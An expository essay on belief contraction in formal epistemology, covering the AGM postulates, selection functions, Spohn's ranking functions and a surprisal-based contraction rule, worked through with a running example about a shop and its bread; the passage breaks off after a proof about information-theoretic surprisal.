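# Choosing what to give up: ranking functions and the least surprising counterexamples in belief contraction

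## Why giving up a belief leaves a choice

Belief revision, or belief change, is the part of logic that studies how a rational person should change their beliefs when they have to give one up or accept a new one. The theory has three basic operations. Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing. Revision adds a sentence and removes whatever would otherwise make the result inconsistent. Contraction removes a sentence and adds nothing.

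There are clean cases of contraction, though it can look artificial because most people who drop a belief do so after learning something that contradicts it. *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (Bonanno, 2023) describes a prosecutor who believes that a defendant is guilty because the defendant confessed, and who then discovers that the confession was extorted. The discovery removes the reason for believing in guilt but is no evidence of innocence, so the prosecutor should end up with an open mind.

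Beliefs support one another, so a person can rarely give up one and keep all the rest, and logic often does not settle which others must go. Casini and Straccia repeat a textbook example in *Belief change based on knowledge measures*. Someone believes that Juan was born in Puerto Carreño, that José was born in Puerto Ayacucho, and that compatriots are people born in the same country, then learns that Juan and José are compatriots. The two towns are close together, but Puerto Carreño is in Colombia and Puerto Ayacucho is in Venezuela. The person can restore consistency by dropping either birthplace, dropping the rule about compatriots, or weakening both birthplace beliefs to say only that each man was born in one of the two towns.

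*On the logic of theory change* (Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, 1985) gave the theory its standard form, which researchers call AGM after the three men's initials. Alchourrón and Makinson came to the subject from law. Makinson's annotated list of publications, *David Makinson*, traces the initial ideas to a 1981 paper in which they used orderings of regulations to resolve contradictions and ambiguous derogations (repeals) in a legal code. Gärdenfors came from the study of conditional sentences, and the philosopher Isaac Levi had laid much of the formal groundwork in the 1970s. Computer scientists were meanwhile working on the same problem in databases and reasoning programs. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) starts its history of the field with a bibliography that Jon Doyle and Philip London published in 1980, which already listed about 250 papers.

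### Worlds and belief sets

The language has a finite number n of basic sentences, which can be combined into longer ones using "not", "and", "or", "if … then" and "if and only if". A world assigns true or false to every basic sentence, so there are 2ⁿ worlds. For any sentence α, [α] is the set of worlds in which α is true.

A belief set K is a set of sentences that contains all its logical consequences, so K = Cn(K), where Cn(X) is the set of all logical consequences of X. Nobody's actual beliefs are like this, because nobody has drawn every conclusion. Levi's answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) adopts, is that a belief set contains what a person is committed to believing, whether or not they believe it yet.

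[K] is the set of worlds in which every sentence of K is true, the ways things might be as far as the person's beliefs go. In a finite language, K and [K] carry the same information, because K determines its worlds, and the sentences true in every world of any given set form a belief set that determines those worlds in turn. The more a person believes, the fewer worlds are left open, so giving up beliefs opens more worlds. Expansion by α, written K+α and defined as Cn(K ∪ {α}), therefore shrinks [K] to those of its worlds in which α is true.

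Contraction by α, written K÷α, has to enlarge [K]. The person believes α as long as it is true in every open world, so to stop believing it, they must admit at least one counterexample, a world where α is false.

### The shop

Suppose someone believes that a shop is open (o) and that it has bread (b). These are the only basic sentences, so there are four worlds: "open, bread", "open, no bread", "closed, bread" and "closed, no bread". The only world in [K] is "open, bread". The person then learns that the neighbour who said the shop was open was guessing. They now have no reason to think the shop is either open or closed, so they have to give up o.

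Crossing o off the list is not enough, because K also contains b and "if there is bread, then the shop is open", which together imply o. K contains the conditional because it is true in the one open world. The person has to choose whether to drop the conditional, b, or both. In terms of worlds, the person chooses which "closed" worlds to admit.

| Counterexample worlds admitted | Open worlds afterwards | What the person still believes |
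|---|---|---|
| "closed, bread" | "open, bread"; "closed, bread" | There is bread (b) |
| "closed, no bread" | "open, bread"; "closed, no bread" | The shop is open if and only if there is bread (o ↔ b) |
| both | "open, bread"; "closed, bread"; "closed, no bread" | If the shop is open, then there is bread (o → b) |

Any of these could be sensible. Keeping b suits a person who saw the bread van arrive that morning. Keeping "open if and only if bread" suits a person who knows the baker bakes on opening days and on no others. Someone who doesn't know how the bread and the opening hours are related can keep only "if open, then bread". Yet all of these people started from the same belief set K, and nothing in K distinguishes them.

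### Candidates, and why each one adds a single world

Keeping b or keeping "open if and only if bread" gives up no more than necessary, whereas the cautious third result gives up more. A candidate for giving up α is a subset of K that does not imply α but would if any other sentence of K were added. The literature calls candidates remainders and writes K⊥α for the set of them. The belief "if open, then bread" does not generate a candidate, because a person could add b back to it without being committed to o.

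Candidates are much simpler to describe in terms of worlds. Suppose K contains α and α is not a logical truth. Then C is a candidate exactly when [C] consists of [K] plus one counterexample world.

We first show that every candidate is logically closed. If a subset C of K does not imply α, then adding all of C's consequences gives a set that still does not imply α and, because K is closed, is still a subset of K. A candidate cannot be enlarged in this way, so it already contains all its consequences.

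Now let C be any candidate. Since C is part of K, every world in [K] is in [C]. Since C does not imply α, α is false at some world w in [C]. Let K_w be the set of all sentences that are true at w and at every world in [K]. Every sentence in C is true at all those worlds, so C is part of K_w. K_w is a part of K that does not imply α, because α is false at w. Since C is a candidate, no such part of K strictly contains it, so C and K_w are the same set.

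In the other direction, start from any counterexample world w. K_w is a part of K and does not imply α. Suppose that some larger part D of K also failed to imply α. The worlds of D would include [K] and would all lie within [K] plus w, which leaves only two possibilities. If [D] is just [K], then α is true throughout it and D implies α after all. If [D] is [K] plus w, then everything in D is true throughout [K] and at w, so D is no larger than K_w. Either way there is no such D, and K_w is a candidate. ∎

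Casini and Straccia prove a version of this theorem that assumes a probability distribution over worlds. In their version, only counterexample worlds with nonzero probability yield candidates.

The theorem also implies that giving up one belief removes at least half of K, although most of the lost sentences are idle consequences of little interest. Up to logical equivalence, a sentence is a set of worlds, and K contains the sentences whose sets include all of [K]. Admitting one more world w removes every sentence that is false at w, which is exactly half of K. In the shop example, K has eight sentences that differ in meaning. Each candidate keeps four of them, and the result that admits both "closed" worlds keeps two, "if open, then bread" and the logical truth.

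### Counting the ways

Each counterexample world gives one candidate, so if α is false in m worlds, there are m candidates. As long as K contains α, its other beliefs don't affect this number. A person with opinions on everything has as many candidates as a person who believes only α.

A person need not settle on one candidate. Alchourrón and Makinson had at first studied contractions that do, but the 1985 paper introduced a more general construction. A selection function γ picks one or more of the candidates, and the result of contraction is what the picked candidates have in common:

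K÷α = ⋂ γ(K⊥α).

If α is a logical truth, there are no candidates, and by convention K stays as it is. Keeping only what several candidates have in common means admitting all of their worlds. For example, someone who cannot decide between b and "open if and only if bread" keeps only what both imply, which is "if open, then bread". The two extremes are picking a single candidate every time (maxichoice) and picking all of them every time (full meet). *On the Link between Partial Meet, Kernel, and Infra Contraction* (2014) proves that any belief set lying between the full meet result and some maxichoice result also comes from some selection of candidates.

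With m candidates there are 2ᵐ − 1 ways to pick at least one, and each gives a different belief set. For the shop, m is 2, so there are three results. The more worlds α rules out, the more results are possible. "The shop is open or there is bread" is false only in the world "closed, no bread", so a person who gives it up has no choice and is left with "open if and only if bread". "The shop is open and there is bread" is false in three worlds, so giving it up has seven possible results.

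The number of possible results grows very quickly with the size of the language. Casini and Straccia work with a small set of beliefs about birds in a language of five basic sentences, one of which is "it flies". Sixteen of the 32 worlds are counterexamples to that sentence, so logic alone allows 65,535 results of giving it up. Their probability distribution narrows the sixteen to three, which leaves seven possible results. A language with ten basic sentences has 1,024 worlds. Giving up one basic sentence then leaves 512 counterexamples to choose from, and the number of possible selections, 2⁵¹² − 1, has 155 digits.

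### The postulates

An alternative to constructing a result is to list conditions that any reasonable result should meet, such as the eight AGM postulates for contraction.

- Closure: K÷α = Cn(K÷α). The result is again a belief set, with all its consequences in it.
- Inclusion: K÷α ⊆ K. Giving up a belief brings in no new ones.
- Vacuity: if α ∉ K, then K÷α = K. A person who does not believe α has nothing to give up.
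- Success: if α is not a logical truth, then α ∉ K÷α. The person really does stop believing α.
- Extensionality: if α and β are logically equivalent, then K÷α = K÷β. Only the content of α matters, not its wording.
- Recovery: K ⊆ (K÷α)+α. Giving up α and then adding it back restores every original belief.
- Conjunctive overlap: (K÷α) ∩ (K÷β) ⊆ K÷(α∧β). A belief that survives giving up α, and also survives giving up β, survives giving up "α and β".
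- Conjunctive inclusion: if α ∉ K÷(α∧β), then K÷(α∧β) ⊆ K÷α. If a person who gives up "α and β" loses α in the process, then whatever survives that also survives giving up α alone.

Some of these postulates are disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics of success point out that a person may refuse to withdraw some sentences that are not logical truths, and critics of inclusion argue that the information that prompted the change should be among the beliefs afterwards. Recovery is the most disputed of the eight, and some constructions do not satisfy it.

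The first six postulates can be restated as conditions on worlds. Suppose again that K contains α and that α is not a logical truth. (Vacuity covers the case in which K does not contain α.) Inclusion means that [K÷α] keeps every world of [K]. Success means that [K÷α] also contains at least one counterexample world. Recovery means that every added world is a counterexample. If the person admitted a new world in which α is true, that world would still be open after adding α back, and the person would have fewer beliefs than at the start. Closure guarantees that the worlds determine the result, and extensionality that the choice of worlds depends only on which worlds make α false. Together, the six postulates require [K÷α] to be [K] plus one or more counterexample worlds, but they don't further restrict which ones.

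In the shop example, closure, inclusion and success alone would permit six results for giving up o, since the person could also admit "open, no bread" alongside any of the choices in the table. Someone who admitted all four worlds would have no opinions left about the shop, and on learning that it was open after all, would still have no idea about the bread. Recovery excludes the three results that admit "open, no bread", leaving the three that selection functions produce.

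Alchourrón and colleagues proved that a contraction operation satisfies the first six postulates if and only if some selection function generates it. This is a strong result because it connects a list of plausible-sounding demands to an explicit procedure. But the postulates don't pick out a single answer, because every selection function, even a quite disorderly one, generates a contraction that satisfies them.

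### Revision makes the same choice

The choice does not go away when a person learns something definite. Write K∗α for the revision of K by α. The Levi identity defines revision through contraction:

K∗α = (K÷¬α)+α.

An agent accepts α by giving up ¬α and then adding α. The contraction has to come first because adding α to a belief set that contains ¬α yields a contradiction. Every sentence follows from a contradiction, so the original beliefs can't be recovered from the result.

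Suppose the person at the shop sees a "closed" sign and accepts ¬o. They first give up o in one of the three ways, then discard the worlds in which the shop is open. The remaining worlds are exactly the counterexample worlds they admitted when they gave up o. If they kept b, they now believe that the shop is closed with bread inside. If they kept "open if and only if bread", they believe that it is closed and has no bread. If they kept only "if open, then bread", they believe that it is closed and have no view about bread.

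The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a political example with the same structure. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a proposal to subsidise the steel industry, and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds these as two separate beliefs. Bob instead holds the belief about the party and the belief that Ms. Smith will vote for the proposal if and only if the party supports it. Their belief sets are identical. When both learn that the party will not support the proposal, Abe still believes that Ms. Smith will vote for it, while Bob now believes that she will not. The AGM model can represent this difference only in their selection functions.

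The Harper identity runs the other way and defines contraction through revision:

K÷α = K ∩ (K∗¬α).

After giving up α, a person keeps the current beliefs that they would still hold if they came to accept that α was false. If a contraction satisfies the postulates, using it to define revision by the Levi identity and then applying the Harper identity gives back the original contraction. This works because the first step isolates the counterexample worlds and the second adds the worlds of [K] back to them.

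Bonanno interprets the Harper idea in terms of conditionals, which may be the easiest way to understand what a selection function contains. On this reading, a person who gives up α keeps a belief ψ exactly when they believe that if α were false, ψ would be true. Bonanno proves that, under natural conditions on the conditional, this rule gives exactly the AGM contractions. In the shop example, the question is whether there would be bread if the shop were closed. A person who answers yes keeps b, one who answers no keeps "open if and only if bread", and one who cannot say keeps "if open, then bread".

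### What the postulates leave open

Unlike the first six postulates, conjunctive overlap and conjunctive inclusion connect how a person gives up one sentence to how the same person gives up others, without restricting how the person may give up any single sentence considered alone.

Conjunctive inclusion forbids the following policy. When someone gives up "the shop is open and there is bread", they add only the world "closed, no bread" to those they consider possible. When they instead give up "the shop is open", they add only "closed, bread". Each step is fine by itself, but both worlds were available both times, and the person chose differently. Giving up the conjunction also removed the belief that the shop is open, so conjunctive inclusion requires every belief that survived it to survive giving up "the shop is open" alone. The belief "the shop is open if and only if there is bread" survives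 the first but not the second.

In the shop example, K contains seven sentences, up to equivalence, that a person could give up. Three of them are false in a single world and allow only one result each. Another three (o, b, and "open if and only if bread") are false in two worlds and allow three results each, and "open and bread" allows seven. The first six postulates therefore allow 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 complete policies, and adding the last two leaves 13.

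Each of those 13 corresponds to one way of ranking the worlds "closed, bread", "closed, no bread" and "open, no bread" by preference, with ties allowed, and the policy is always to admit the most preferred counterexamples to the sentence in question. Six of the rankings have no ties, six have a tie between two worlds, and one has all three tied. This too is an instance of a general theorem from the 1985 paper. A contraction satisfies all eight postulates if and only if its selection function always picks the best candidates according to some transitive preference relation among them.

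The full set of postulates guarantees that an orderly person chooses as if by a ranking of the possibilities, but it does not determine which ranking. In the original problem of giving up o, the postulates still allow all three results. Of the 13 policies, five keep b, five keep "open if and only if bread", and three keep only "if open, then bread".

I don't think this is an oversight in the theory. Abe and Bob are both reasonable, and if the postulates were strong enough to force one result, one of them would count as irrational. But anyone who wants to apply the theory must supply the preferences, and Almeida and Casals count this among the main obstacles to building working systems, because AGM offers little guidance on how to obtain them from users, data or experts. One well-developed proposal is to use a ranking function to grade worlds by how surprising they would be, and to admit the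 least surprising counterexamples.

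## How a ranking function picks the counterexample worlds

A ranking function gives each world a number that measures how firmly the person disbelieves that it is the actual world. The person does not disbelieve the worlds with rank 0, and these worlds make up [K].

The German philosopher Wolfgang Spohn developed ranking functions in a thesis he submitted in 1983. *Ordinal conditional functions* (Spohn 1988), which described his aim to English-speaking readers, sets out a formal account of plain belief, in which a person holds a proposition true, holds it false, or does neither, and of how such beliefs change. Spohn thought that AGM could generally explain only one step of revision, but he did not see the two theories as rivals. *Ranking Functions, AGM Style* names Gärdenfors's early papers on belief change as the ancestor of ranking functions.

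### Grades of disbelief

Let W be the set of all worlds. A proposition is a set of worlds, and κ(α) is short for κ([α]). A ranking function κ assigns to each proposition a whole number 0, 1, 2, … or ∞, in such a way that for all propositions A and B:

- κ(W) = 0
- κ(∅) = ∞
- κ(A ∪ B) = min{κ(A), κ(B)}

A proposition's rank is how firmly a person disbelieves it, with rank 0 meaning no disbelief at all. Nobody should disbelieve that some world is actual, so W has rank 0, and a contradiction has the highest possible rank. By the third condition, a person disbelieves "A or B" exactly as firmly as whichever of the two they disbelieve less.

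Applying the third condition repeatedly shows that a proposition has the rank of its lowest-ranked world. In a finite language, it is therefore enough to rank the worlds, with at least one of them at 0. Huber proves in *Ranking Functions and Rankings on Languages* that every ranking of the sentences of a countable language comes from some ranking of worlds, so starting with worlds excludes nothing. This matters because people have opinions about sentences and seldom about whole worlds. Huber's example is someone who strongly disbelieves that a bottle of Schilcher wine costs less than one euro, but who knows too little about wine to list the possibilities.

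A person believes A when κ(not-A) > 0, meaning they disbelieve not-A. A person with no opinion about A gives rank 0 to both A and not-A. They cannot give both a positive rank, because A and not-A together make up W, which has rank 0, so nobody with a ranking function believes both a proposition and its negation. A person also believes the conjunction of any two propositions they believe, because if κ(not-A) and κ(not-B) are both positive, so is the smaller of the two, which is the rank of "not-A or not-B". A person believes A exactly when A is true at every world of rank 0. The sentences they believe form a belief set K in the AGM sense, and [K] is the set of rank-0 worlds.

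Ordinary belief is vaguer than this. Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, imagines a person who says they believe Angela Merkel will be chancellor again but hesitates when asked whether they really believe it. Ranks can accommodate this hesitation with a stricter standard for belief, which requires κ(not-A) to be above some threshold z before a person counts as believing A. Beliefs remain consistent and closed under conjunction whatever z is, for the same reasons as before. A probability threshold doesn't guarantee this, because two propositions can each be probable enough when their conjunction is not.

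In *Belief Revision II*, Huber (2014) proposes that a person's grade of disbelief in A corresponds to the number of independent and minimally reliable sources that would have to report A before the person stopped disbelieving it. Disbelief to degree 2 therefore takes more such reports to overturn than disbelief to degree 1. Huber admits that real sources are rarely independent or minimally reliable, so this is an idealisation, but it gives the numbers a meaning that does not depend on feelings of confidence.

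In the shop example, suppose the person knows that the baker sometimes sells out early, would be more surprised to find the shop closed than sold out, and has no idea whether a closed shop would have bread in it.

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| "open, bread" | 0 |
| "open, no bread" | 1 |
| "closed, bread" | 2 |
| "closed, no bread" | 2 |

The lowest-ranked world without bread has rank 1, so κ(¬b) = 1. The lowest-ranked "closed" world has rank 2, so κ(¬o) = 2. The person believes both o and b, and believes o more firmly.

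### Conditional ranks and potential surprise

The conditional rank of B given A is the grade to which the person disbelieves B on the supposition that A is true:

κ(B|A) = κ(A ∩ B) − κ(A), provided that κ(A) is finite.

Rearranged, this becomes κ(A ∩ B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A). A person's disbelief in "A and B" is their disbelief in A plus the disbelief they would have in B if A were true. In the shop example, κ(¬o|¬b) = 2 − 1 = 1, so the person would still believe that the shop was open if they supposed it had no bread. If they supposed the shop was closed, b and ¬b would both have rank 0, and they would have no opinion about bread.

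Conditional ranks also give a reason to accept the third condition in the definition. Assume that a person's beliefs should be consistent on any supposition they can entertain, so that κ(B|A) and κ(not-B|A) are never both positive. Take two propositions A and B that exclude each other, and suppose that one of them is true. On that supposition, not-A is equivalent to B, so A or B must have conditional rank 0, which means it has the same rank as A ∪ B. The other cannot rank lower than A ∪ B, because conditional ranks are never negative. So κ(A ∪ B) is the smaller of κ(A) and κ(B).

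The economist G. L. S. Shackle had worked out most of this structure by 1949. He thought probabilities were unsuitable for describing uncertainty about one-off events, so he proposed measuring how surprised a person would be if a hypothesis turned out true. In Spohn's modern statement of the theory, a function of potential surprise y assigns 0 to W and 1 to the impossible proposition, and y(A ∪ B) = min{y(A), y(B)}. Apart from the scale, these are the conditions for a ranking function. Levi brought Shackle's functions into philosophy in 1967 and used them to explain how firm beliefs change. Spohn arrived at the structure independently and noticed the resemblance only later.

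Shackle never settled on a notion of conditional surprise. In 1961 he considered the analogue of κ(A ∩ B) = κ(A) + κ(B|A) and rejected it. Spohn suggests he may have done so because he thought of surprise as an ordering, whereas adding and subtracting make sense only for amounts. A single contraction requires only an ordering.

### The rule

A person who gives up α admits the counterexample worlds with the lowest rank:

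[K÷α] = [K] ∪ {w : α is false at w, and κ(w) = κ(¬α)}.

Someone who gives up a belief has to admit at least one counterexample to it. If they admitted a higher-ranked counterexample and left out a lower-ranked one, they would be taking seriously a possibility they disbelieve more firmly than one they still dismiss.

The formula also covers the cases in which there is nothing to give up. If the person does not believe α, its lowest-ranked counterexamples have rank 0 and so are in [K]. If α is a logical truth, it has no counterexamples. The formula assumes that every world has a finite rank, because the person could never come to take a world with rank ∞ seriously. Spohn (2007), in *Measuring Ranks via the Complete Laws of Iterated Contraction*, leaves contraction undefined for a belief whose counterexamples all have rank ∞.

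With the ranks above, the rule gives a result for each of the seven beliefs that the person at the shop could give up.

| Belief given up | Ranks of its counterexamples | Worlds admitted | Strongest remaining belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| open and bread | 1, 2, 2 | "open, no bread" | o |
| bread (b) | 1, 2 | "open, no bread" | o |
| open if and only if bread | 1, 2 | "open, no bread" | o |
| if open, then bread | 1 | "open, no bread" | o |
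| open (o) | 2, 2 | "closed, bread"; "closed, no bread" | if open, then bread |
| if bread, then open | 2 | "closed, bread" | b |
| open or bread | 2 | "closed, no bread" | open if and only if bread |

Someone who learns that the report of bread was a guess gives up b but still believes the shop is open. The postulates alone would also allow them to keep only "open if and only if bread", or only "if bread, then open".

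Giving up o is harder because the two "closed" worlds tie at rank 2. The rule as stated admits both, so the person gives up b as well but keeps "if open, then bread". This result fits the person, who has no view about bread in a closed shop, though it doesn't settle whether people should always admit every tied world. If "closed, no bread" had rank 3, the person would admit only "closed, bread" and keep b.

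We can also test a single belief without listing all the worlds. A belief ψ in K survives giving up α exactly when κ(¬ψ|¬α) > 0, which means that ψ is true at all the lowest-ranked worlds where α is false. Any world where both α and ψ are false then ranks higher than κ(¬α), so κ(¬α ∧ ¬ψ) − κ(¬α) is positive. Bonanno states this test with conditionals, and the ranks determine its result. For example, κ(¬o|¬b) is 1, so o survives giving up b, whereas κ(¬b|¬o) is 0, so b does not survive giving up o.

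### Why the rule satisfies the postulates

Let κ be a ranking function whose rank-0 worlds are [K], and let M(α) be the set of lowest-ranked counterexamples to α. The rule then gives [K÷α] = [K] ∪ M(α). In a finite language, one belief set is part of another exactly when its worlds include all the other's worlds, so each postulate can be restated as a claim about worlds. The rule satisfies the first six directly. For a belief that the person can give up, they require only that [K÷α] be [K] plus one or more counterexamples, and that the choice depend only on which worlds make α false. The rule meets both requirements. If α is a tautology or is not believed, M(α) adds nothing to [K].

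The two conjunctive postulates depend on how the ranks compare. Both use the fact that a world is a counterexample to "α and β" exactly when it is a counterexample to α or to β.

If a belief survives giving up α and also survives giving up β, conjunctive overlap requires it to survive giving up "α and β". Such a belief is true throughout [K÷α] and [K÷β], so it is enough to show that every world in M(α∧β) belongs to M(α) or M(β). Take a world w in M(α∧β). At least one of α and β is false at w, and we can suppose it is α. Every counterexample to α is also a counterexample to "α and β", so none ranks lower than w. So w is one of the lowest-ranked counterexamples to α, and belongs to M(α).

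Conjunctive inclusion applies when a person who gives up "α and β" loses α in the process. Whatever else they keep must then survive giving up α alone. Since they lost α, it is false at some world v in [K÷(α∧β)]. If v is in [K], the person never believed α, and giving it up changes nothing, so every belief in K survives. Otherwise v is in M(α∧β), so no counterexample to "α and β" ranks lower than v, and in particular no counterexample to α does. The lowest-ranked counterexamples to α therefore have the same rank as v, which puts all of them in M(α∧β). A person who gives up α alone admits no world that they would not have admitted in giving up the conjunction, so they lose nothing more. ∎

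The last step works only if any two worlds are comparable. Otherwise, a lowest counterexample to α might be neither above nor below v and could be missing from M(α∧β).

The proof also explains what was wrong with the policy that conjunctive inclusion forbids in the shop example. The policy's choice for "open and bread" requires "closed, no bread" to rank below "closed, bread", but its choice for o requires the reverse, so no ranking can produce both choices.

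A person who gives up a conjunction gives up whichever conjunct they believe less firmly, or both if they believe them equally firmly. With a ranking function, K÷(α∧β) is K÷α if κ(¬α) < κ(¬β), K÷β if κ(¬α) > κ(¬β), and what those two have in common if κ(¬α) = κ(¬β). Caridroit, Konieczny and Marquis (2017), in *Contraction in propositional logic*, prove that, given the other postulates, the two conjunctive ones are together equivalent to the rule that K÷(α∧β) is always one of these three sets. In the shop example, the person believes b less firmly than o, so giving up "open and bread" has the same result as giving up b.

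### Every AGM contraction comes from a ranking

The converse holds too. The 1985 theorem gave a version of it for preferences among candidates, and Grove (1988), in *Two modellings for theory change*, proved one for worlds. Grove adapted the nested spheres, or sets of worlds, that the philosopher David Lewis had used for conditionals, and put [K] at the centre. To give up α, a person finds the smallest sphere that contains a counterexample to α and admits all the counterexamples in it. Any ranking function yields such a system, with a sphere for each n that contains the worlds ranked n or lower. In the shop example, the spheres are "open, bread" alone, then the two "open" worlds, and then all four worlds. The second is the smallest that contains a world without bread, so a person who gives up b admits "open, no bread".

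In 1991 the computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated the result for revision in finite languages, using orders instead of spheres. They assigned each belief set an order of all the worlds, with ties allowed, and called the assignment faithful if it meets three conditions: the worlds of [K] tie with one another, they come strictly before all other worlds, and logically equivalent beliefs have the same order. An operation satisfies the revision postulates if and only if some faithful assignment generates it, with K∗α consisting of the sentences true at all the lowest α-worlds. Caridroit and colleagues proved the matching theorem for contraction. They say the result is not very surprising, because it follows from older theorems through the Levi and Harper identities. They prove it directly because those identities can fail in weaker logics and are hard to express for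 repeated changes.

The proof uses a person's behaviour to discover their order. For any two worlds u and v outside [K], we ask the person to give up the sentence that is false at u and v and true everywhere else. They have to admit u, v, or both. If they admit only u, then u comes lower in their order than v, and if they admit both, the two worlds tie.

In the shop example, giving up o means comparing the two "closed" worlds, and the person admits both. Giving up b means comparing "open, no bread" with "closed, no bread", and giving up "open if and only if bread" means comparing "open, no bread" with "closed, bread". In both of these cases the person admits only "open, no bread". From these results an observer could work out that "open, no bread" is the least surprising of the three worlds and that the two "closed" worlds tie behind it.

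It remains to show that these pairwise comparisons always fit together into one order, and that the order predicts every other contraction. Caridroit and colleagues do this by a long series of cases, but there is a shorter route from the same definition. Let ÷ be a contraction from K that satisfies all eight postulates. For any non-empty set X of worlds outside [K], let c(X) be the worlds that the person admits on giving up the sentence false at exactly the worlds in X. By the first six postulates, c(X) contains at least one world, and all its worlds come from X. The conjunctive postulates become:

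- Overlap: c(X ∪ Y) ⊆ c(X) ∪ c(Y).
- Inclusion: if c(X ∪ Y) contains a world from X, then c(X) ⊆ c(X ∪ Y).

We write u ≤ v if u is in c({u, v}). For any two worlds, u ≤ v or v ≤ u (or both), because the person has to admit at least one of them. We now show that c(X) contains exactly the worlds u in X such that u ≤ v for every v in X.

Suppose first that u is in c(X), and let v be any other world in X. Split X into {u, v} and the rest. By overlap, u is in c({u, v}) or in what the person would admit from the rest. Since u is not among the rest, it is in c({u, v}), so u ≤ v.

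Now suppose u ≤ v for every v in X. The person admits some world from X, say v. Since c(X) contains v, which is in {u, v}, all of c({u, v}) is in c(X) by inclusion. And u is in c({u, v}) because u ≤ v, so u is in c(X).

Finally, the comparisons are transitive. Suppose that u ≤ v and v ≤ w, and let X be {u, v, w}. If w is in c(X), then by inclusion so is all of c({v, w}), which contains v. If v is in c(X), then by the same reasoning so is u. The person has to admit at least one of the three, so in every case u is in c(X), and by the first part of the argument u ≤ w. ∎

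Casini and Straccia turn an order of finitely many worlds into a ranking function. They give the worlds of [K] rank 0, the lowest of the remaining worlds rank 1, the lowest of those still left rank 2, and so on. The lowest-ranked counterexamples to any belief are then exactly the ones that the person admits when giving up that belief.

The order is also unique, because the choice between u and v fixes how the two compare. *Characterization of Logic Program Revision as an Extension of Propositional Revision* (2015) notes that each revision operator likewise has one faithful order. This uniqueness is why the 13 acceptable policies in the shop example match the 13 possible orders of the three worlds outside [K]. The ranks 0, 1, 2, 2 give one of these orders, with "open, no bread" first and the other two worlds tied.

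The theorem has limits. In a faithful assignment, the order depends only on what the person believes, so one assignment cannot describe both Abe and Bob, who have the same belief set but different orders. *The Realizability of Revision and Contraction Operators in Epistemic Spaces* (2024) instead attaches the order to a person's whole state of mind, of which the belief set is only a part, and restates the contraction theorem in that form. The argument above also relied on having finitely many worlds. With infinitely many basic sentences, an order may lack a lowest counterexample to some belief, and *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (2021) gives an example in which the finite theorem fails for this reason.

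Spohn points out that because the postulates and rankings match exactly, someone who finds ranking functions sensible can take the match as support for the postulates, while someone who rejects a postulate, such as recovery, can take it as evidence against the ranking rule.

### One contraction reveals only the order

Suppose a second person at the shop gives the four worlds the ranks 0, 5, 9, 9 instead of 0, 1, 2, 2. Whichever belief the two people have to give up, they will reach the same answer, because the rule depends only on which counterexamples rank lowest, and the two rankings agree on this for every set of worlds. The same is true of any other ranking that puts the worlds in this order.

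Single contractions therefore reveal which of two beliefs a person holds more firmly, but not how much more firmly. An observer can make the comparison by asking the person to give up the conjunction and seeing which belief goes. Gärdenfors called this comparison epistemic entrenchment and proved that it completely determines an AGM contraction.

For this reason, some belief revision theorists suspect that the numbers are invented and don't correspond to anything in a person's beliefs. Spohn replies that a theoretical quantity can be meaningful without being defined by observable behaviour, and that repeated contractions reveal the sizes of the gaps between ranks anyway.

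The gaps between ranks matter even before a person gives anything up, because they determine what counts as a reason for a belief. On Spohn's definition, A is a reason for a belief B if the person believes B more firmly given A than given not-A, that is, if κ(not-B|A) > κ(not-B|not-A). Suppose three people rank the worlds in the order "open, bread", "open, no bread", "closed, bread", "closed, no bread", but with different numbers.

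| Ranks, in that order | κ(¬b\|o) | κ(¬b\|¬o) | What being open means for bread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 6, 7 | 5 | 1 | a reason to believe in it |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | irrelevant |
| 0, 1, 2, 10 | 1 | 8 | a reason against it |

All three make the same single contractions, yet they disagree about whether an open shop is evidence of bread.

Spohn thinks that AGM has no adequate way to express such differences. On the natural AGM definition, ψ is independent of φ if learning φ and learning ¬φ would leave the person with the same attitude to ψ. Everything a person believes is then independent of everything on which they have no opinion, because learning something compatible with their beliefs removes none of them. In Spohn's example, someone expects a job candidate to be hired but does not know whether she speaks French. French would be a further qualification, so her speaking it should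 count in favour of the belief that she will get the job. But the AGM definition makes the two independent, because the person expects her to be hired either way. With ranks, the person's disbelief that she will be turned down can have degree 3 given that she speaks French and degree 1 given that she does not.

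## Measuring surprise in bits

Information theory measures surprise in bits, which are calculated from probabilities. Casini and Straccia use this measure to build a contraction rule, which they posted as a preprint in 2024 and published in a journal in 2026. The rule works like the ranking rule, with improbable worlds in place of high-ranked ones. But the probabilities of separate worlds add up while their ranks do not, so a person who follows the rule can end up believing things that are probably false.

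### Surprisal

The framework has a probability distribution P over worlds. Casini and Straccia interpret the probabilities as frequencies, such as the share of birds that fly, rather than degrees of confidence, so P stays the same when a person's beliefs change. The person uses P to choose what to give up. Most probabilistic theories of belief change instead represent a person's beliefs as a distribution and study how that distribution should change.

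The probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where it is true, and P(K) is the total probability of [K]. Worlds with probability 0 count as impossible, so a person may conclude anything that is true in all the possible worlds of [K]. The only requirement on K is that P(K) > 0.

Casini and Straccia want a function s that measures how much a person learns about the actual world from a sentence, and they impose three conditions on s.

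- A tautology has s = 0, and a contradiction has s = ∞.
- The more probable a sentence is, the lower its s, and equally probable sentences have the same s.
- If φ and ψ are independent, so that P(φ∧ψ) = P(φ) · P(ψ), then s(φ∧ψ) = s(φ) + s(ψ).

Apart from the choice of unit, only one function meets these conditions:

s(φ) = −log₂ P(φ).

Casini and Straccia take this result from Claude Shannon's work on information theory, but a short proof is available. By the second condition s depends only on probability, so we can write it as f(p). By the third, f(pq) = f(p) + f(q), and so f(pⁿ) = n·f(p). Choose the unit so that f(½) = 1, which makes f(2⁻ᵐ) = m. Now take any p strictly between 0 and 1 and any n, and find the m for which pⁿ lies between 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺¹⁾ and 2⁻ᵐ. Since f falls as probability rises, n·f(p) lies between m and m+1. So does −n·log₂ p. The two values f(p) and −log₂ p therefore differ by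 at most 1/n, and since n can be as large as we like, they are equal. ∎

The proof requires independent sentences of every probability, so it assumes that the same f applies to all distributions. A single distribution over a few worlds may have no nontrivial independent pairs, in which case the third condition rules out few choices of f.

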